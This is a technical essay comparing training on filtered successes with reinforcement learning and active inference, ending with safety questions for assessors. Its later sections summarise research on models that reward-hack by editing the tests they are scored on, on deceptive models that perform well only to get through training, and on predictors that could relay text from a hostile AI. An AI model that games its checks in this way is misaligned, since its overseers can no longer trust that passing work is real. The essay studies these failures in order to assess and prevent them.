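REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning method that samples episodes from the current policy and adjusts its parameters in the direction that most quickly raises the expected return. Write θ for the parameters, $\rho(\pi_\theta)$ for the success rate, and $\ell(\pi_\theta)$ for the training loss on successful episodes, which is low when the model predicts their actions well. If the current policy has just produced those episodes, then

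$$-\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\pi_\theta) = \frac{1}{\rho(\pi_\theta)}\nabla_\theta\,\rho(\pi_\theta).$$

One gradient step of imitation on fresh successes is therefore a REINFORCE step with a different step size. In the running example with the faithful label, let θ be the log-odds of gambling. At the start, θ is 0 and the success rate is 0.3. The derivative of the success rate with respect to θ is −0.1, and dividing it by 0.3 gives −1/3 for the right-hand side. The left-hand side is the gambling share among successes minus the current gambling share, 1/6 − 1/2, which is also −1/3.

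After that step, the two methods give different results. If the developer keeps training on the old batch, the gambling share settles at 1/6, the same as in that batch. If the developer collects a new batch before every step, the share keeps falling towards zero.

Generating and checking a language model's attempts often takes far more resources than extra training steps on existing ones. When a policy-gradient method reuses older attempts, it has to correct for their having come from an earlier model. Russo points out that success conditioning needs no such correction, because its target is defined by the model that produced the attempts. The developer can therefore train on one batch until the model fits it well before generating another.

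The identity also means that training on successes depends on the reward, as reinforcement learning does. Suppose a coding model's honest patches pass the tests 90% of the time, and a trick that exploits the tests always passes. If the model uses the trick once in 1,000 attempts, one round of exact conditioning raises the rate to only about 1.1 in 1,000. After 66 rounds, the trick would account for more than half of all attempts.

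### Actions that disappear

Repeating the update can't restore an action whose probability is zero. The method can also lose whole states, because the update is undefined in any state from which the starting policy never earns a reward. Brun and Sun treat such a state as the end of the episode, so the method never learns to act in it.

In theory, exact updates never eliminate an action that has any chance of earning a reward, so the agent keeps collecting data on every such action. Brun and Sun see this as an advantage over policy iteration, which settles on one action per state and so gathers no data on the others. In practice, a finite batch can miss an action. If an action always succeeds but the behaviour policy takes it only 1% of the time, a batch of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that estimates probabilities from counts would then permanently give that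 action a probability of zero. A neural network would probably still give it a small probability, but the agent might not try it again for many rounds.

In the more extreme case of the 20-card game, the proof guarantees that the policy will eventually always play diamonds, but 1,000 random games have only about a 0.1% chance of including a win with 20 diamonds. In almost every real training run, the policy would learn to open with a heart and keep doing so.

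Chance can also remove the better of two similar actions, an effect biologists call genetic drift. With Russo's slot machines, 100 pulls produce about 50 successes. The better arm's share of those successes varies by about 7 percentage points from batch to batch, while conditioning raises its expected share by only half a point. If the developer keeps repeating the process with 100-pull batches, the agent ends up always pulling the worse arm in just over a quarter of runs. With 1,000 pulls per batch, the agent would almost never end up there.

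Russo suggests adding exploration when collecting data, so the policy that produces the episodes differs from the one the designer intends to use. If the agent in the running example acted at random in 10% of the recorded episodes, repeated conditioning on the faithful label would leave it gambling 1.3% of the time outside those episodes. Its average return would be 4.95 instead of 5, but neither action could disappear permanently.

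## Deciding whether expected free energy is expected utility

A success-conditioned agent explores deliberately only if its designer adds exploration separately. Active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience, builds exploration into expected free energy, the score it uses to rank the agent's plans. The agent predicts that it will get the outcomes it prefers, and acts to make this prediction true. For example, an animal that predicts it will be warm moves out of the cold. The designer writes the preferences as a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy.

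Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of how good each outcome is, and expected return is one example. Whether expected free energy ranks plans the same way depends on the temperature, what the agent can observe, and which part of the model contains the randomness.

### Two ways to write the score

Write $a$ for a plan, $s$ for the hidden state of the world and $o$ for the outcome the agent observes. The distribution $q$ contains the agent's predictions, and $C(o)$ contains its preferences. The expected free energy of a plan is

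$$G(a) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,s \mid a)}\left[\log q(s \mid a) - \log \tilde p(o,s)\right],$$

where $\tilde p$ is the biased model, in which preferred outcomes are common. This model is the product of $C(o)$ and $\tilde p(s \mid o)$, the probability of each state given the outcome. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, approximate the second factor with $q(s \mid o,a)$, the belief the agent would hold after seeing the outcome. The score becomes

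$$G(a) = -\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid a)}[\log C(o)] - \mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid a)}\left[\text{KL}(q(s \mid o,a) \,\|\, q(s \mid a))\right].$$

The first expectation is the average log preference. The second is the information gain, which is how far, on average, the outcome will move the agent's beliefs. Lower scores are better, so the agent seeks both.

By Bayes' rule, the information gain equals the entropy of the predicted outcomes minus the average entropy of the outcome once the state is known. Substituting this gives the other common form:

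$$G(a) = \underbrace{\text{KL}(q(o \mid a) \,\|\, C(o))}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid a)}\left[H(p(o \mid s))\right]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

Risk here means the distance between predicted and preferred outcomes. Ambiguity is the noise in what the agent sees. A broken gauge that shows random numbers produces varied outcomes, but all the variety is ambiguity, so the agent learns nothing from reading the gauge.

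*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) defines risk over states instead of outcomes. It treats the two versions as equal whenever the agent's inference is exact, but they can differ even then. Suppose an agent can lock a door or leave it open, and will never see the door again. Its preferences assign 99% probability to the door being locked. Over states, leaving the door open has a risk of $-\log 0.01 = 4.61$ and locking it has a risk of 0.01. Over outcomes, both plans have a risk of zero because the agent sees the same thing either way. The versions agree if each outcome reveals the state.

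### The gamble without the optimism

In the running example, the agent sees the payment, and we can set each outcome's preference in proportion to the exponential of its reward. The three preferences must add up to 1, so each is divided by $e^{10} + e^5 + e^0$, whose logarithm is 10.01. The scores are

$$G(\text{safe}) = 10.01 - 5 = 5.01, \qquad G(\text{gamble}) = 10.01 - 1 - 0.33 = 8.68.$$

The agent chooses the safe option. The gap of 3.67 is the difference of 4 in expected reward minus 0.33 for the entropy of the gamble's outcome.

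Exact inference favors the gamble because it averages the same exponentials before taking the logarithm. Expected free energy takes the logarithm first, which turns each exponential back into a reward, and then averages the rewards under the true odds. The gamble's rewards therefore contribute their average of 1, instead of the 7.70 given by exact inference.

A different distortion remains, because the entropy term favors plans with unpredictable results. At temperature $T$, the safe action leads by $4/T - 0.33$, so the agent switches to the gamble above a temperature of about 12.3. Lowering the temperature therefore helps here, whereas exact inference chose the gamble below 2.28. In a fully observed choice with $N$ possible outcomes, the agent loses at most $T\log N$ of expected reward.

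That limit can still be large. Suppose an agent chooses between a certain reward of 5 and a worthless ticket with one of 1,000 equally likely serial numbers. If each serial number counts as a separate outcome with a reward of 0, the ticket's entropy of 6.91 exceeds the reward of 5 at temperature 1, and the agent takes the ticket. The designer can prevent this by dividing the preference for "nothing" equally among the serial numbers, which cancels the entropy exactly.

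The entropy term also disappears if the model puts the randomness in the observation instead of the state. The calculation above treats the result of the coin toss as a state that the payment reveals. A designer could instead define the state as "has gambled" and treat the payment as a noisy observation of it. The agent then learns nothing about the state from the payment, so the information gain is zero and the gap is exactly 4. The odds and payments are the same, but expected free energy is now expected utility, with $\log C(o)$ as the utility.

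### When active inference maximizes reward

*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) describes active inference as a theory from which most, and arguably all, standard rules for good decisions follow when some kind of uncertainty is ignored. Da Costa and colleagues explain that dropping ambiguity from expected free energy leaves the risk term, and then dropping the entropy of the predicted outcomes leaves expected utility.

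This shows only that expected utility is one part of a longer formula. Expected utility can also include information seeking. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, points out that seeking information is a special case of Bayesian decision theory, in which the utility of an observation is how much it changes the agent's beliefs.

Da Costa and colleagues prove that any plan minimizing expected free energy also maximizes expected reward among fixed plans in the limit of zero temperature, where the preferences put all their weight on the most rewarding outcomes. If several plans tie, the agent picks the one that leaves its future states most varied and its observations clearest. The proofs assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and infers hidden states exactly.

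Optimal behaviour also requires the agent to react to what happens. The standard scheme gives each fixed sequence of actions a weight of $\exp(-G)$, adds up the weights of all sequences that begin with the same action, and selects the action with the largest total. At zero temperature, this is optimal when only one decision remains, but not in general for longer tasks.

Suppose an agent can either take a certain 6 or watch a coin land and then win 10 if it names the correct side. The standard scheme, like marginal MAP, evaluates plans fixed in advance. A plan that names a side in advance is right only half the time and earns 5 on average, so the scheme takes the 6. An agent that chose its answer after seeing the coin would always win 10.

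Sophisticated inference, the recursive scheme that Friston and colleagues introduced, evaluates an action by assuming that the agent will choose its later actions well:

$$G(a \mid s) = \text{KL}(q(s' \mid s,a) \,\|\, C(s')) + \mathbb{E}\left[G(a' \mid s')\right],$$

where $a'$ is the best action in the next state $s'$. At zero temperature, Da Costa and colleagues show that this is the same as backward induction, the method of solving a task from its last decision to its first. It is therefore optimal over any finite number of steps. The published algorithm uses approximate inference, so the guarantee doesn't fully carry over to it.

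The theorem gives active inference no advantage over expected utility, because active inference's extra terms can only break ties at zero temperature. Any difference in what the agent values can arise only at positive temperatures.

### Curiosity for its own sake

Friston and colleagues illustrate that difference with a three-armed slot machine. One outer arm increases the player's winnings and the other reduces them, but the player doesn't know which is which. The middle arm pays nothing and reveals the answer. A player who commits to an outer arm can't switch. Friston and colleagues argue that this game confounds agents based on Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff.

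That is true only of fixed sequences. Suppose the good arm adds 1 and the bad arm subtracts 1. Pulling the middle arm and then the left one averages 0, but pulling the middle arm and then whichever arm it identifies as good always earns 1. An agent that maximizes expected utility over policies therefore starts with the middle arm too. Gershman argues more generally that in a sequence of decisions, information is valuable because it improves later choices, so the designer doesn't need to add a reward for it.

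The two kinds of agent do differ when information is useless. Suppose an agent can give up reward to learn how a fair coin landed, and nothing else depends on the coin. A maximizer of expected reward gives up nothing. At temperature 1, an active inference agent with no preference about what it sees will give up as much as $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Friston and colleagues accept this consequence. They say expected free energy makes an agent seek more information than a particular task requires, and they regard this as a form of curiosity.

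### Where the formula comes from

Friston and colleagues say that expected free energy follows from first principles about how living systems persist. Millidge and colleagues mention that other objectives are also consistent with active inference, which weakens the case for expected free energy.

The formula gives some reason for doubt. It resembles a KL divergence, but its first term covers only states while its second covers states and outcomes. Adding the missing term, $\log p(o \mid s)$, would make it a proper divergence between the agent's predictions and its biased model. With the same approximation as before, this divergence equals the risk, without the ambiguity. An agent that minimized it would favor varied outcomes but wouldn't care whether they were informative, so it would find the broken gauge as attractive as a working one. The preference for informative outcomes therefore comes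 from leaving out $\log p(o \mid s)$.

Millidge and colleagues attribute the difference between active inference and control as inference to where each method puts value. Control as inference adds an optimality variable and leaves the model of the world unbiased, while active inference biases the agent's prior over what it will observe. They also construct a third version, which biases the probability of an observation given the state. Its objective contains no information gain, and in a suitable setting it matches control as inference exactly. An agent can therefore plan by inference without seeking information, though control as inference still explores through random actions.

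Gershman interprets expected free energy as a form of risk-sensitive control. If $C(o)$ is the agent's prediction of outcomes under its plan, the score becomes the entropy of the outcomes minus the information gain, so unpredictable payments count against a plan unless they are informative. An agent with this objective would prefer a certain payment of 0 to any gamble whose result taught it nothing, however good the odds.

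This conflicts with the running example, where entropy lowered the gamble's score and so made it more attractive. The results differ because Gershman's formula lets preferences change with the plan, while Da Costa and colleagues keep them fixed. With fixed preferences, the agent tries to match the distribution $C$. If $C$ gives outcome A a probability of 70% and outcome B 30%, and the agent sees everything, its ideal plan produces A 70% of the time. An agent whose utility is $\log C(o)$ would produce A every time.

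Gershman concludes that planning with expected free energy can be Bayesian decision theory in different notation, if log preferences and utilities are the same. This is clearly right for the average log preference, but the entropy and information terms need a separate test.

### The independence axiom

Modern versions of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern give conditions under which an agent's choices between lotteries amount to maximizing an expected utility. *Projective Expected Utility* (2008) states the main one, the independence axiom, as follows. For any lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$ and any mixing probability $\alpha$ above zero,

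$$p \succeq q \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succeq \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r,$$

where $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as". Mixing both options with the same third lottery shouldn't change which is better. The axiom was not among those that von Neumann and Morgenstern stated. According to *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022), it emerged from the work that followed theirs, and it is what makes the score of a lottery an expectation. With a continuity condition, it implies that the score is linear in the probabilities.

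Entropy is not linear in probability, so the agent violates the independence axiom. Suppose the agent can see two outcomes, A and B, and prefers them equally. A certain A and a certain B then have the same score. If each is mixed with A in equal parts, the first is still a certain A, but the second becomes a coin toss between A and B, which scores better by 0.69. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between the two mixtures.

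A trader could exploit this. Suppose the agent has A, and the trader offers to swap it for a coin toss between A and B, for a fee of 0.5. At temperature 1, the agent accepts because it values the toss at 0.69. After the toss, it again holds a known outcome and will pay for another toss. If it evaluates each offer separately, it keeps paying without ever getting anything it prefers to A.

The other terms can satisfy the axiom:

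- **Ambiguity** is linear in the probabilities of the states. It works like a fixed fine for entering each state, equal to the noise in what the agent would see there.
- **Information gain about a fixed fact**, such as which slot machine is better, is the entropy of the agent's current belief minus the average entropy of its later belief. The current belief is the same for every plan. The rest is an expected utility if we count the later belief as part of the outcome.
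- **Information gain about a state that the plan changes** is different, because the entropy of the belief before the observation then depends on the plan. This brings back the nonlinear term.

An agent that is curious about how the world is can therefore still maximize an expected utility, but an agent that values unpredictable futures can't. The curious agent's utility depends on what it believes as well as on what it gets.

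*Projective Expected Utility* describes the von Neumann–Morgenstern setting as appropriate for objective chance with known frequencies. The trader's coin is fair and the agent knows it, so the violation occurs inside that setting. Active inference deals largely with ignorance, where one could argue that the axiom doesn't apply, but that defence doesn't cover this case.

### Deriving the score as variational inference

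Most programs that minimize expected free energy compute it for each plan, or search a tree of plans, and then choose. Under the theory, however, an agent should do everything by minimizing one quantity, the variational free energy, which measures the mismatch between its beliefs and its model. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) remove the separate step of evaluating and choosing plans by multiplying the model by three factors, which they call epistemic priors.

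One factor favors plans with varied future states, another favors states that produce clear observations, and the third favors observations that teach the agent about unknown parameters. With these factors, the variational free energy becomes

$$F[q] = \mathbb{E}_{q(a)}[G(a)] + \text{complexity} + \text{constant},$$

where complexity is the KL divergence of the agent's beliefs from the original model. The best distribution over plans then weights each plan by its prior probability, multiplied by the exponential of minus its expected free energy and complexity.

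The extra factors are unusual priors because they depend on the beliefs that the inference is supposed to produce, so the program has to find beliefs and priors that are consistent with each other. The factors must also stay unnormalized, because rescaling them to add up to 1 would introduce terms that vary with the beliefs. Nuijten and colleagues say they constructed the factors to produce this decomposition. The result shows that an inference program can minimize expected free energy, but not that inference requires an agent to do so.

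They compared five methods in three simulated tasks. In the T-maze, a reward lies in the left or right arm, and a cue in another location shows which. The Reactivity Maze extends the task in which Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku's agent could turn down a control and settle for a smaller reward. Turning it down now raises the probability of a safe exit with a reward of 0.33. With the control at its maximum, the correct one of two goals gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one a penalty of 1. A cue reveals the correct goal, then sends the agent to a random location. In DoorKey, the agent sees only a three-by-three area around itself and has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal.

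| Method | T-maze, success rate | Reactivity Maze, average reward | DoorKey, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference with the extra factors | 100% | 1.00 | 89% |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 0.96 | Task too large |
| Standard scheme with fixed plans | 100% | 0.56 | Task too large |
| Planning inference | 52% | 0.18 | 89% |
| Marginal inference | 48% | 0.33 | 4% |

The first two tasks used 200 episodes per method and the third used 100. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku proposed planning inference, while marginal inference yields the posterior policy. Neither method visited the cue in either maze. The standard scheme visited it in only 66% of Reactivity Maze episodes, since a fixed plan can't account for how the agent will react later.

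An agent that maximized expected reward by planning over its future beliefs would visit the cue in both mazes, because doing so raises its expected reward to the maximum of 1. The planning method in the experiments let actions depend on the agent's location but not on what the cue had shown, so the cue had no value within a plan. The results therefore don't show that maximizing expected reward makes an agent ignore useful information. The method is also a poor stand-in for a maximizer in the Reactivity Maze, where it averaged 0.18, although always taking the safe exit earns 0.33. The experiments do show that a bonus for information can replace planning over beliefs, which often takes a lot of computation.

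In DoorKey, the agent comes across the key and the door as it moves around, and the extra factors did not change the success rate. The agent with the extra factors took about 31 steps on average, compared with 27 for planning inference.

*Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) places active inference in the same family as the types of inference that Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku compared. The active inference objective adds two entropy terms to that of marginal inference, one that favors unpredictable transitions and another that penalizes noisy observations. The first term is the one that breaks the independence axiom.

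### What information is worth

Adding information gain to reward requires a conversion factor between nats and units of reward, which the temperature provides. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) prove in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* that no fixed factor works for an agent that has to learn its environment's transition probabilities.

The paper compares active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning method that adds a safety margin to each action's estimated value. Both agents start with the same beliefs and learn from data in the same way. The versions that always take the highest-scoring action differ only in their exploration bonus. The paper gives worst-case proofs but no experiments.

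After an agent tries an action $N$ times, the error in the action's estimated value is typically proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, but the information gain from another try is proportional to $1/N$. The agent's incentive to explore therefore fades before its estimates are accurate enough to rely on.

Suppose, in a variant of the running example, that the gamble wins 60% of the time, so it averages 6, but the agent doesn't know this and starts by treating all winning probabilities as equally likely. Ten tries produce four wins or fewer about one time in six. After exactly four wins, the agent estimates the gamble's average at 4.2, so safe seems better by 0.8. Another try would yield about 0.04 nats of information, which is far too little to make up that difference at temperature 1. Playing safe reveals nothing about the gamble, so an agent with only this bonus never tries it again.

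Kandemir and Çelikok construct a task with four states, two actions and two steps in which this happens with probability at least 1/24, however many episodes follow, so average regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Choosing actions at random in proportion to their exponentiated scores doesn't help, because at a fixed temperature the agent never stops taking bad actions. The bonus for unpredictable states causes the same growth in regret even if the agent is told all the rewards and transition probabilities, because it keeps giving up reward to reach states whose randomness it already understands.

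Their correction multiplies the square root of the information gain by the range of possible future values and a logarithmic factor. The bonus then shrinks at the same rate as the error. If the agent's description of the states is accurate, its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. The bound is still worse than the one for Bayes-UCBVI by a factor of the square root of the number of states that an action can lead to, so it is three times as high if an action has nine possible next states. For an agent with one fixed reward function, information gain therefore gives no better guarantee than an ordinary margin for error.

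The corrected agent does better than Bayes-UCBVI when an adversary chooses the agent's goals after looking at its data. Bayes-UCBVI's margin covers the likely error in the value of one goal, so an adversary can pick a goal that exploits errors in the data. Bayes-UCBVI's regret can then grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes. Information gain measures uncertainty about the whole distribution of next states, whatever the goal, so the corrected agent's regret still grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

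This protection comes with higher regret. In the hardest tasks constructed, regret exceeds the regret for a fixed goal by a factor of about $S^{1/4}$ for any agent, where $S$ is the number of states, and by about $\sqrt{S}$ for agents that don't learn from past goals. With 10,000 states, these factors are 10 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The larger factor applies to active inference because it treats a goal only as a preference to act on. A goal set by someone who knows the environment also carries information about how the environment works, but the agent's model can't use that information.

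Curiosity can also mislead an agent that is learning which observations belong to the same state. Kandemir and Çelikok describe a task where one action earns less but produces many different-looking observations of the same state. An active inference agent prefers that action even when it knows the correct grouping, the rewards and the odds of moving between states, because it learns more about what the state looks like from each new observation. If there are more than about twice as many distinct observations as episodes, it never sees enough of them to stop preferring that action.

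## Judging whether a success-conditioned predictor is safer than a maximizer

One system can have a lower average return than another and still be safer to run, because its mistakes are smaller or its faults grow slowly enough for someone to notice them. Conditioning on success produces cautious behavior in some tasks and reckless behavior in others. To compare it fairly with maximizing, we have to use the same measure of success for both methods. Otherwise a bad result may come from the measure rather than the method.

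### The limit on one update

A success rate can't exceed 1, so Bayes' rule puts a ceiling on every action's new probability:

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) \le \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)}{V(s)}.$$

If the behaviour policy succeeds half the time, one exact update can at most double the probability of any action, however well that action exploits a flaw in the measure. With deterministic dynamics, this limit also applies to whole episodes from the same starting state. After one update, the coding model's use of its test exploit rose only from 1 to about 1.1 in 1,000 attempts. A maximizer of the pass rate would use the exploit every time, because the exploit always passes.

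Russo calls exact conditioning conservative because it hardly changes the policy when it fails to raise the success rate much. A developer can see before deployment that the policy has hardly changed.

This protection weakens as tasks get harder. If the behaviour policy succeeds 1% of the time, one update can make an action 100 times as likely. If only an exploit ever succeeds, one update produces a policy that always uses the exploit. Staying close to the behaviour policy also doesn't provide safety if that policy was already dangerous.

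### A label that hides the cost of failure

A yes-or-no label treats all failures alike. Suppose a success is worth 1. Action A succeeds 99% of the time and otherwise loses 1,000, while action B succeeds 95% of the time and fails harmlessly. If the behaviour policy picks each half the time, 1,000 episodes typically look like this:

| Action | Episodes | Successes | Failures | Loss per failure | Average payoff |
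|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 495 | 5 | 1,000 | −9.01 |
| B | 500 | 475 | 25 | 0 | 0.95 |

A developer who trains on the successes keeps 970 episodes and discards 30. The discarded episodes include the five disasters, each of which counts the same as one of B's harmless failures. The new policy takes A with probability 0.99/(0.99 + 0.95), or 51%. The success rate rises from 97% to 97.04%, as Russo's guarantee requires, but the average payoff falls.

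| Method | Probability of A | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 50% | −4.03 |
| Conditioning on success, once | 51% | −4.13 |
| Conditioning on success, 50 times | 89% | −7.89 |
| Maximizing the success rate | 100% | −9.01 |
| Conditioning on the faithful label, once | 49.7% | −4.01 |
| Maximizing the average payoff | 0% | 0.95 |

Conditioning once on a label does far less damage than maximizing for the same label. But a maximizer that uses the real payoffs avoids A altogether, so whether conditioning is safer depends on which maximizer the designer would otherwise have built.

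The faithful label ranks the actions correctly but barely changes the policy. Because the designer has to fit the loss of 1,000 into a scale from 0 to 1, A's average score is 0.99 and B's is 0.99995. The agent would need 460 rounds to choose B 99% of the time. A designer who knows about the loss would do better to forbid A.

Real payoffs don't help if the records are too short to contain a disaster. In 50 recorded uses of A, there is a 61% chance that none went wrong. A maximizer would then calculate an average payoff of 1 for A and probably choose it too.

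### Targets that the records never reached

If the designer in the running example asks for a return of 20, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, because neither action ever returned 20. A trained network still outputs an action, but the data don't constrain which one. Two networks with the same training loss could output opposite actions.

A target that the records seldom reached is not much better. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the return lost through imperfect training is at most

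$$\frac{C}{\alpha} H^2 \sqrt{2L}.$$

Here $H$ is the episode length and $\alpha$ is the return coverage, as in their earlier bound, except that the coverage must now hold from every state. $L$ is the network's average prediction error, measured as a KL divergence. $C$ is the maximum, over all states, of how much more often the exact return-conditioned policy visits a state than the behaviour policy does.

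In the running example, with returns divided by 10, $C$ and $H$ are both 1. If $L$ is 0.0001, the bound is 0.03 for a target of 5, which half the episodes reach. It rises to 0.28 for a target of 10, which one in 20 episodes reaches. For a target that one in 1,000 episodes reached, the bound would be 14, which guarantees nothing because returns differ by at most 1.

A maximizer can also be badly wrong about actions missing from its data. Return conditioning has its own danger, because anyone who runs the system can raise the target return without retraining it.

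### Predicting people instead of building agents

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers the same trade-off for much more capable systems. It proposes using a powerful language model to predict what people would write, instead of using an agent with its own goals. An operator would describe a situation in which people do valuable work, such as AI safety research, and then read the work the model predicts.

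Their case for safety rests mainly on training. Given good knowledge of the world, accurate prediction is a simple goal to specify, while satisfying human preferences is a complicated one, so they expect training to produce a genuine predictor more reliably than an agent that aims to satisfy those preferences. They fear that training will instead produce a deceptive model, which has some other goal and predicts well only to get through training.

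A genuine predictor can still be dangerous if the operator asks for something very unlikely. Suppose the operator conditions on a complete solution to a hard research problem appearing next year. The model gives people a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it. It also gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile superhuman AI already exists and would publish a convincing fake. Given that a solution appears, the probability that the AI wrote it is

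$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.0001} = 91\%.$$

The model would then predict a text that an AI wrote to manipulate its readers, although the model itself has no hostile aim. If the operator instead asked for an advance that people have a 10% chance of making, the probability of a hostile author would fall to about 1%. As with the gambler, an extreme outcome is strong evidence for whichever rare cause could produce it.

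Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend asking the model for less. An operator can try increasingly unlikely conditions and stop when the results stop improving, because a request beyond the model's ability adds danger without improving the output. This limits the method to work that some group of people could conceivably do. Asking for too little is also risky, since a less careful developer may build something dangerous in the meantime.

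An operator can follow this advice with a Decision Transformer by asking for a moderate return. Hubinger and colleagues compare this use to a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best few percent of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one. They also consider Decision Transformers more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when used carelessly, because a user can just as easily ask for a return far above any in the data.

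Another hazard arises when people act on the predictions. If traders follow a model's forecast that a share price will fall, their selling can make the forecast come true. A model that accounted for this effect could become more accurate by steering events towards predictable outcomes. Training on historical data neither rewards nor penalizes this behaviour, because the model's forecasts never influenced that data.

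One objection to the whole proposal is that a system that carries out the predicted actions of a dangerous agent does the same harm as the agent. Hubinger and colleagues would answer that the operator of a predictor can choose a safer condition, whereas an agent with its own goal may keep pursuing it under any condition. This answer holds only if the model is still a predictor after fine-tuning. They call this assumption the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain.

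They don't exempt models trained on filtered successes. They think fine-tuning on outputs selected for high reward is probably much the same as a reinforcement learning update. Russo's theory supports this when a developer collects new attempts before every training step, but the two methods differ when a developer trains for longer on one batch. Karwowski and Douglas still describe the relation between conditioning and reinforcement learning as an open problem.

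In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical data, then applied reinforcement learning. The models quickly settled on the format of a single data source, usually the most accurate one, which is roughly what repeated conditioning would produce. But in one run with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the model settled on a format that had been less accurate at the start, and overall accuracy fell. Exact conditioning should have favored the more accurate format, so reinforcement learning did not match it exactly in that run.

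### What experiments have measured

The experiment in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing exploitation. A model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It writes the expression in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the tests. It can therefore pass by solving the problem or by changing the tests, and the experimenters can check which it did.

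About 16,000 solutions were collected from OpenAI's o4-mini, and the 15,599 that passed were kept. About 1.2% of these were cheats, which o4-mini sometimes produced when it couldn't find a correct solution. The filter could not remove them, because a successful cheat passes by definition.

Models trained on this data almost never cheated at first. The experimenters then applied reinforcement learning with the same flawed tests as the reward. Several models began to cheat within 100 steps, and one cheated on 96% of problems in the final evaluation. Without the first stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat. When the experimenters removed the cheats from the first stage's data, the most susceptible model hardly cheated during the same reinforcement learning. It solved about 78% of problems honestly, the best result of any condition.

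So imitating filtered successes kept a rare exploit rare, as the ceiling on one update would suggest, but it also left the exploit in place for later training to amplify. The experiment doesn't compare the two methods directly, because the recorded successes came from another model and reinforcement learning came after imitation instead of replacing it.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning, using eight environments where a model can score well without doing the task as intended. In every pair, the later model exploited the scoring more often, by between 32% and 170%. This measures the effect of adding reinforcement learning, but it doesn't test whether training on filtered successes would have been safer.

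Imitation can also spread exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers expected, and Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless a prompt told them to look for exploits. After supervised training on some exploits, GPT-OSS models used others that they had not been trained on. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, models that imitated low-stakes cheating went on to cheat at chess, and some gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

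Even a perfect outcome filter may not stop a model from learning to cheat. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout report that training on correctly labelled outcomes can still make a model cheat more. They generated answers under a prompt that encouraged cheating, removed every answer that cheated, and trained the model on the rest without that prompt. The remaining answers still carried traces of the prompt, and they found that 32% of the reasoning in them stated an intention to pass the tests. The model also learns from this reasoning, which a filter on outcomes doesn't check.

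Selecting by a learned score has a similar weakness. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that ordinary rejection sampling exploits errors in the reward model, and proposes retraining that model to give more pessimistic scores.

Two recent comparisons measure performance but not exploitation. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with training on filtered successes. GRPO led by 10.9 percentage points after one round of filtering, and repeating the filtering for three rounds closed only 3.2 points of that gap. *HexIt* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for a system that divides solid shapes into six-sided blocks. Training on the system's own accepted episodes improved it, while every policy-gradient method made it worse. Two of those methods collapsed without a limit on how far the policy could move. The test was small, and the policy-gradient methods used a different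 reward signal.

No published experiment appears to test whether a language model trained on its own filtered successes takes more or fewer risks than one trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes the effect of fine-tuning on models' attitudes to risk as underexplored.

Such an experiment would start both methods from the same model, with the same prompts and flawed checker. It would include choices like A and B, where some failures are worse than others. It should also compare the two trained models at equal pass rates. Otherwise, the method that learns more slowly could look safer only because it has learned less.

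### Questions for an assessor

Whether a success-conditioned predictor is safer than a maximizer in a particular case depends on the measure of success, the target level, the randomness of the environment, the data and the number of repetitions. Any one of these can change which is safer.

1. What does the measure of success leave out? The assessor should read accepted episodes for exploits and add up the costs of rejected ones. If 1.2% of accepted episodes are cheats, a random sample of 100 has a 30% chance of containing none, while a sample of 400 has less than a 1% chance. If the measure is flawed and a maximizer would have to use it too, one round of conditioning is usually the safer choice. If the maximizer could use the real costs, it may be much safer. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest bounding numerical rewards. With exponential weights at temperature 1, rewards between −2 and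 0 can change the relative odds of two outputs by a factor of at most 7.4.

2. How often did the records reach the target? A count answers this. If one episode in 20 reached it, conditioning can make an action up to 20 times as likely, and a target that no episode reached has no such ceiling. The assessor should also ask who can change the target after deployment, and whether the system refuses targets outside the tested range.

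3. How much of the outcome depends on chance? Repeating the same actions from the same state shows how much the environment varies, and running the checker twice on the same output shows whether the verdict varies too. A high target is much less dangerous if neither varies. If they do vary, the assessor needs the average result for each target, because the best recorded episodes may have been lucky.

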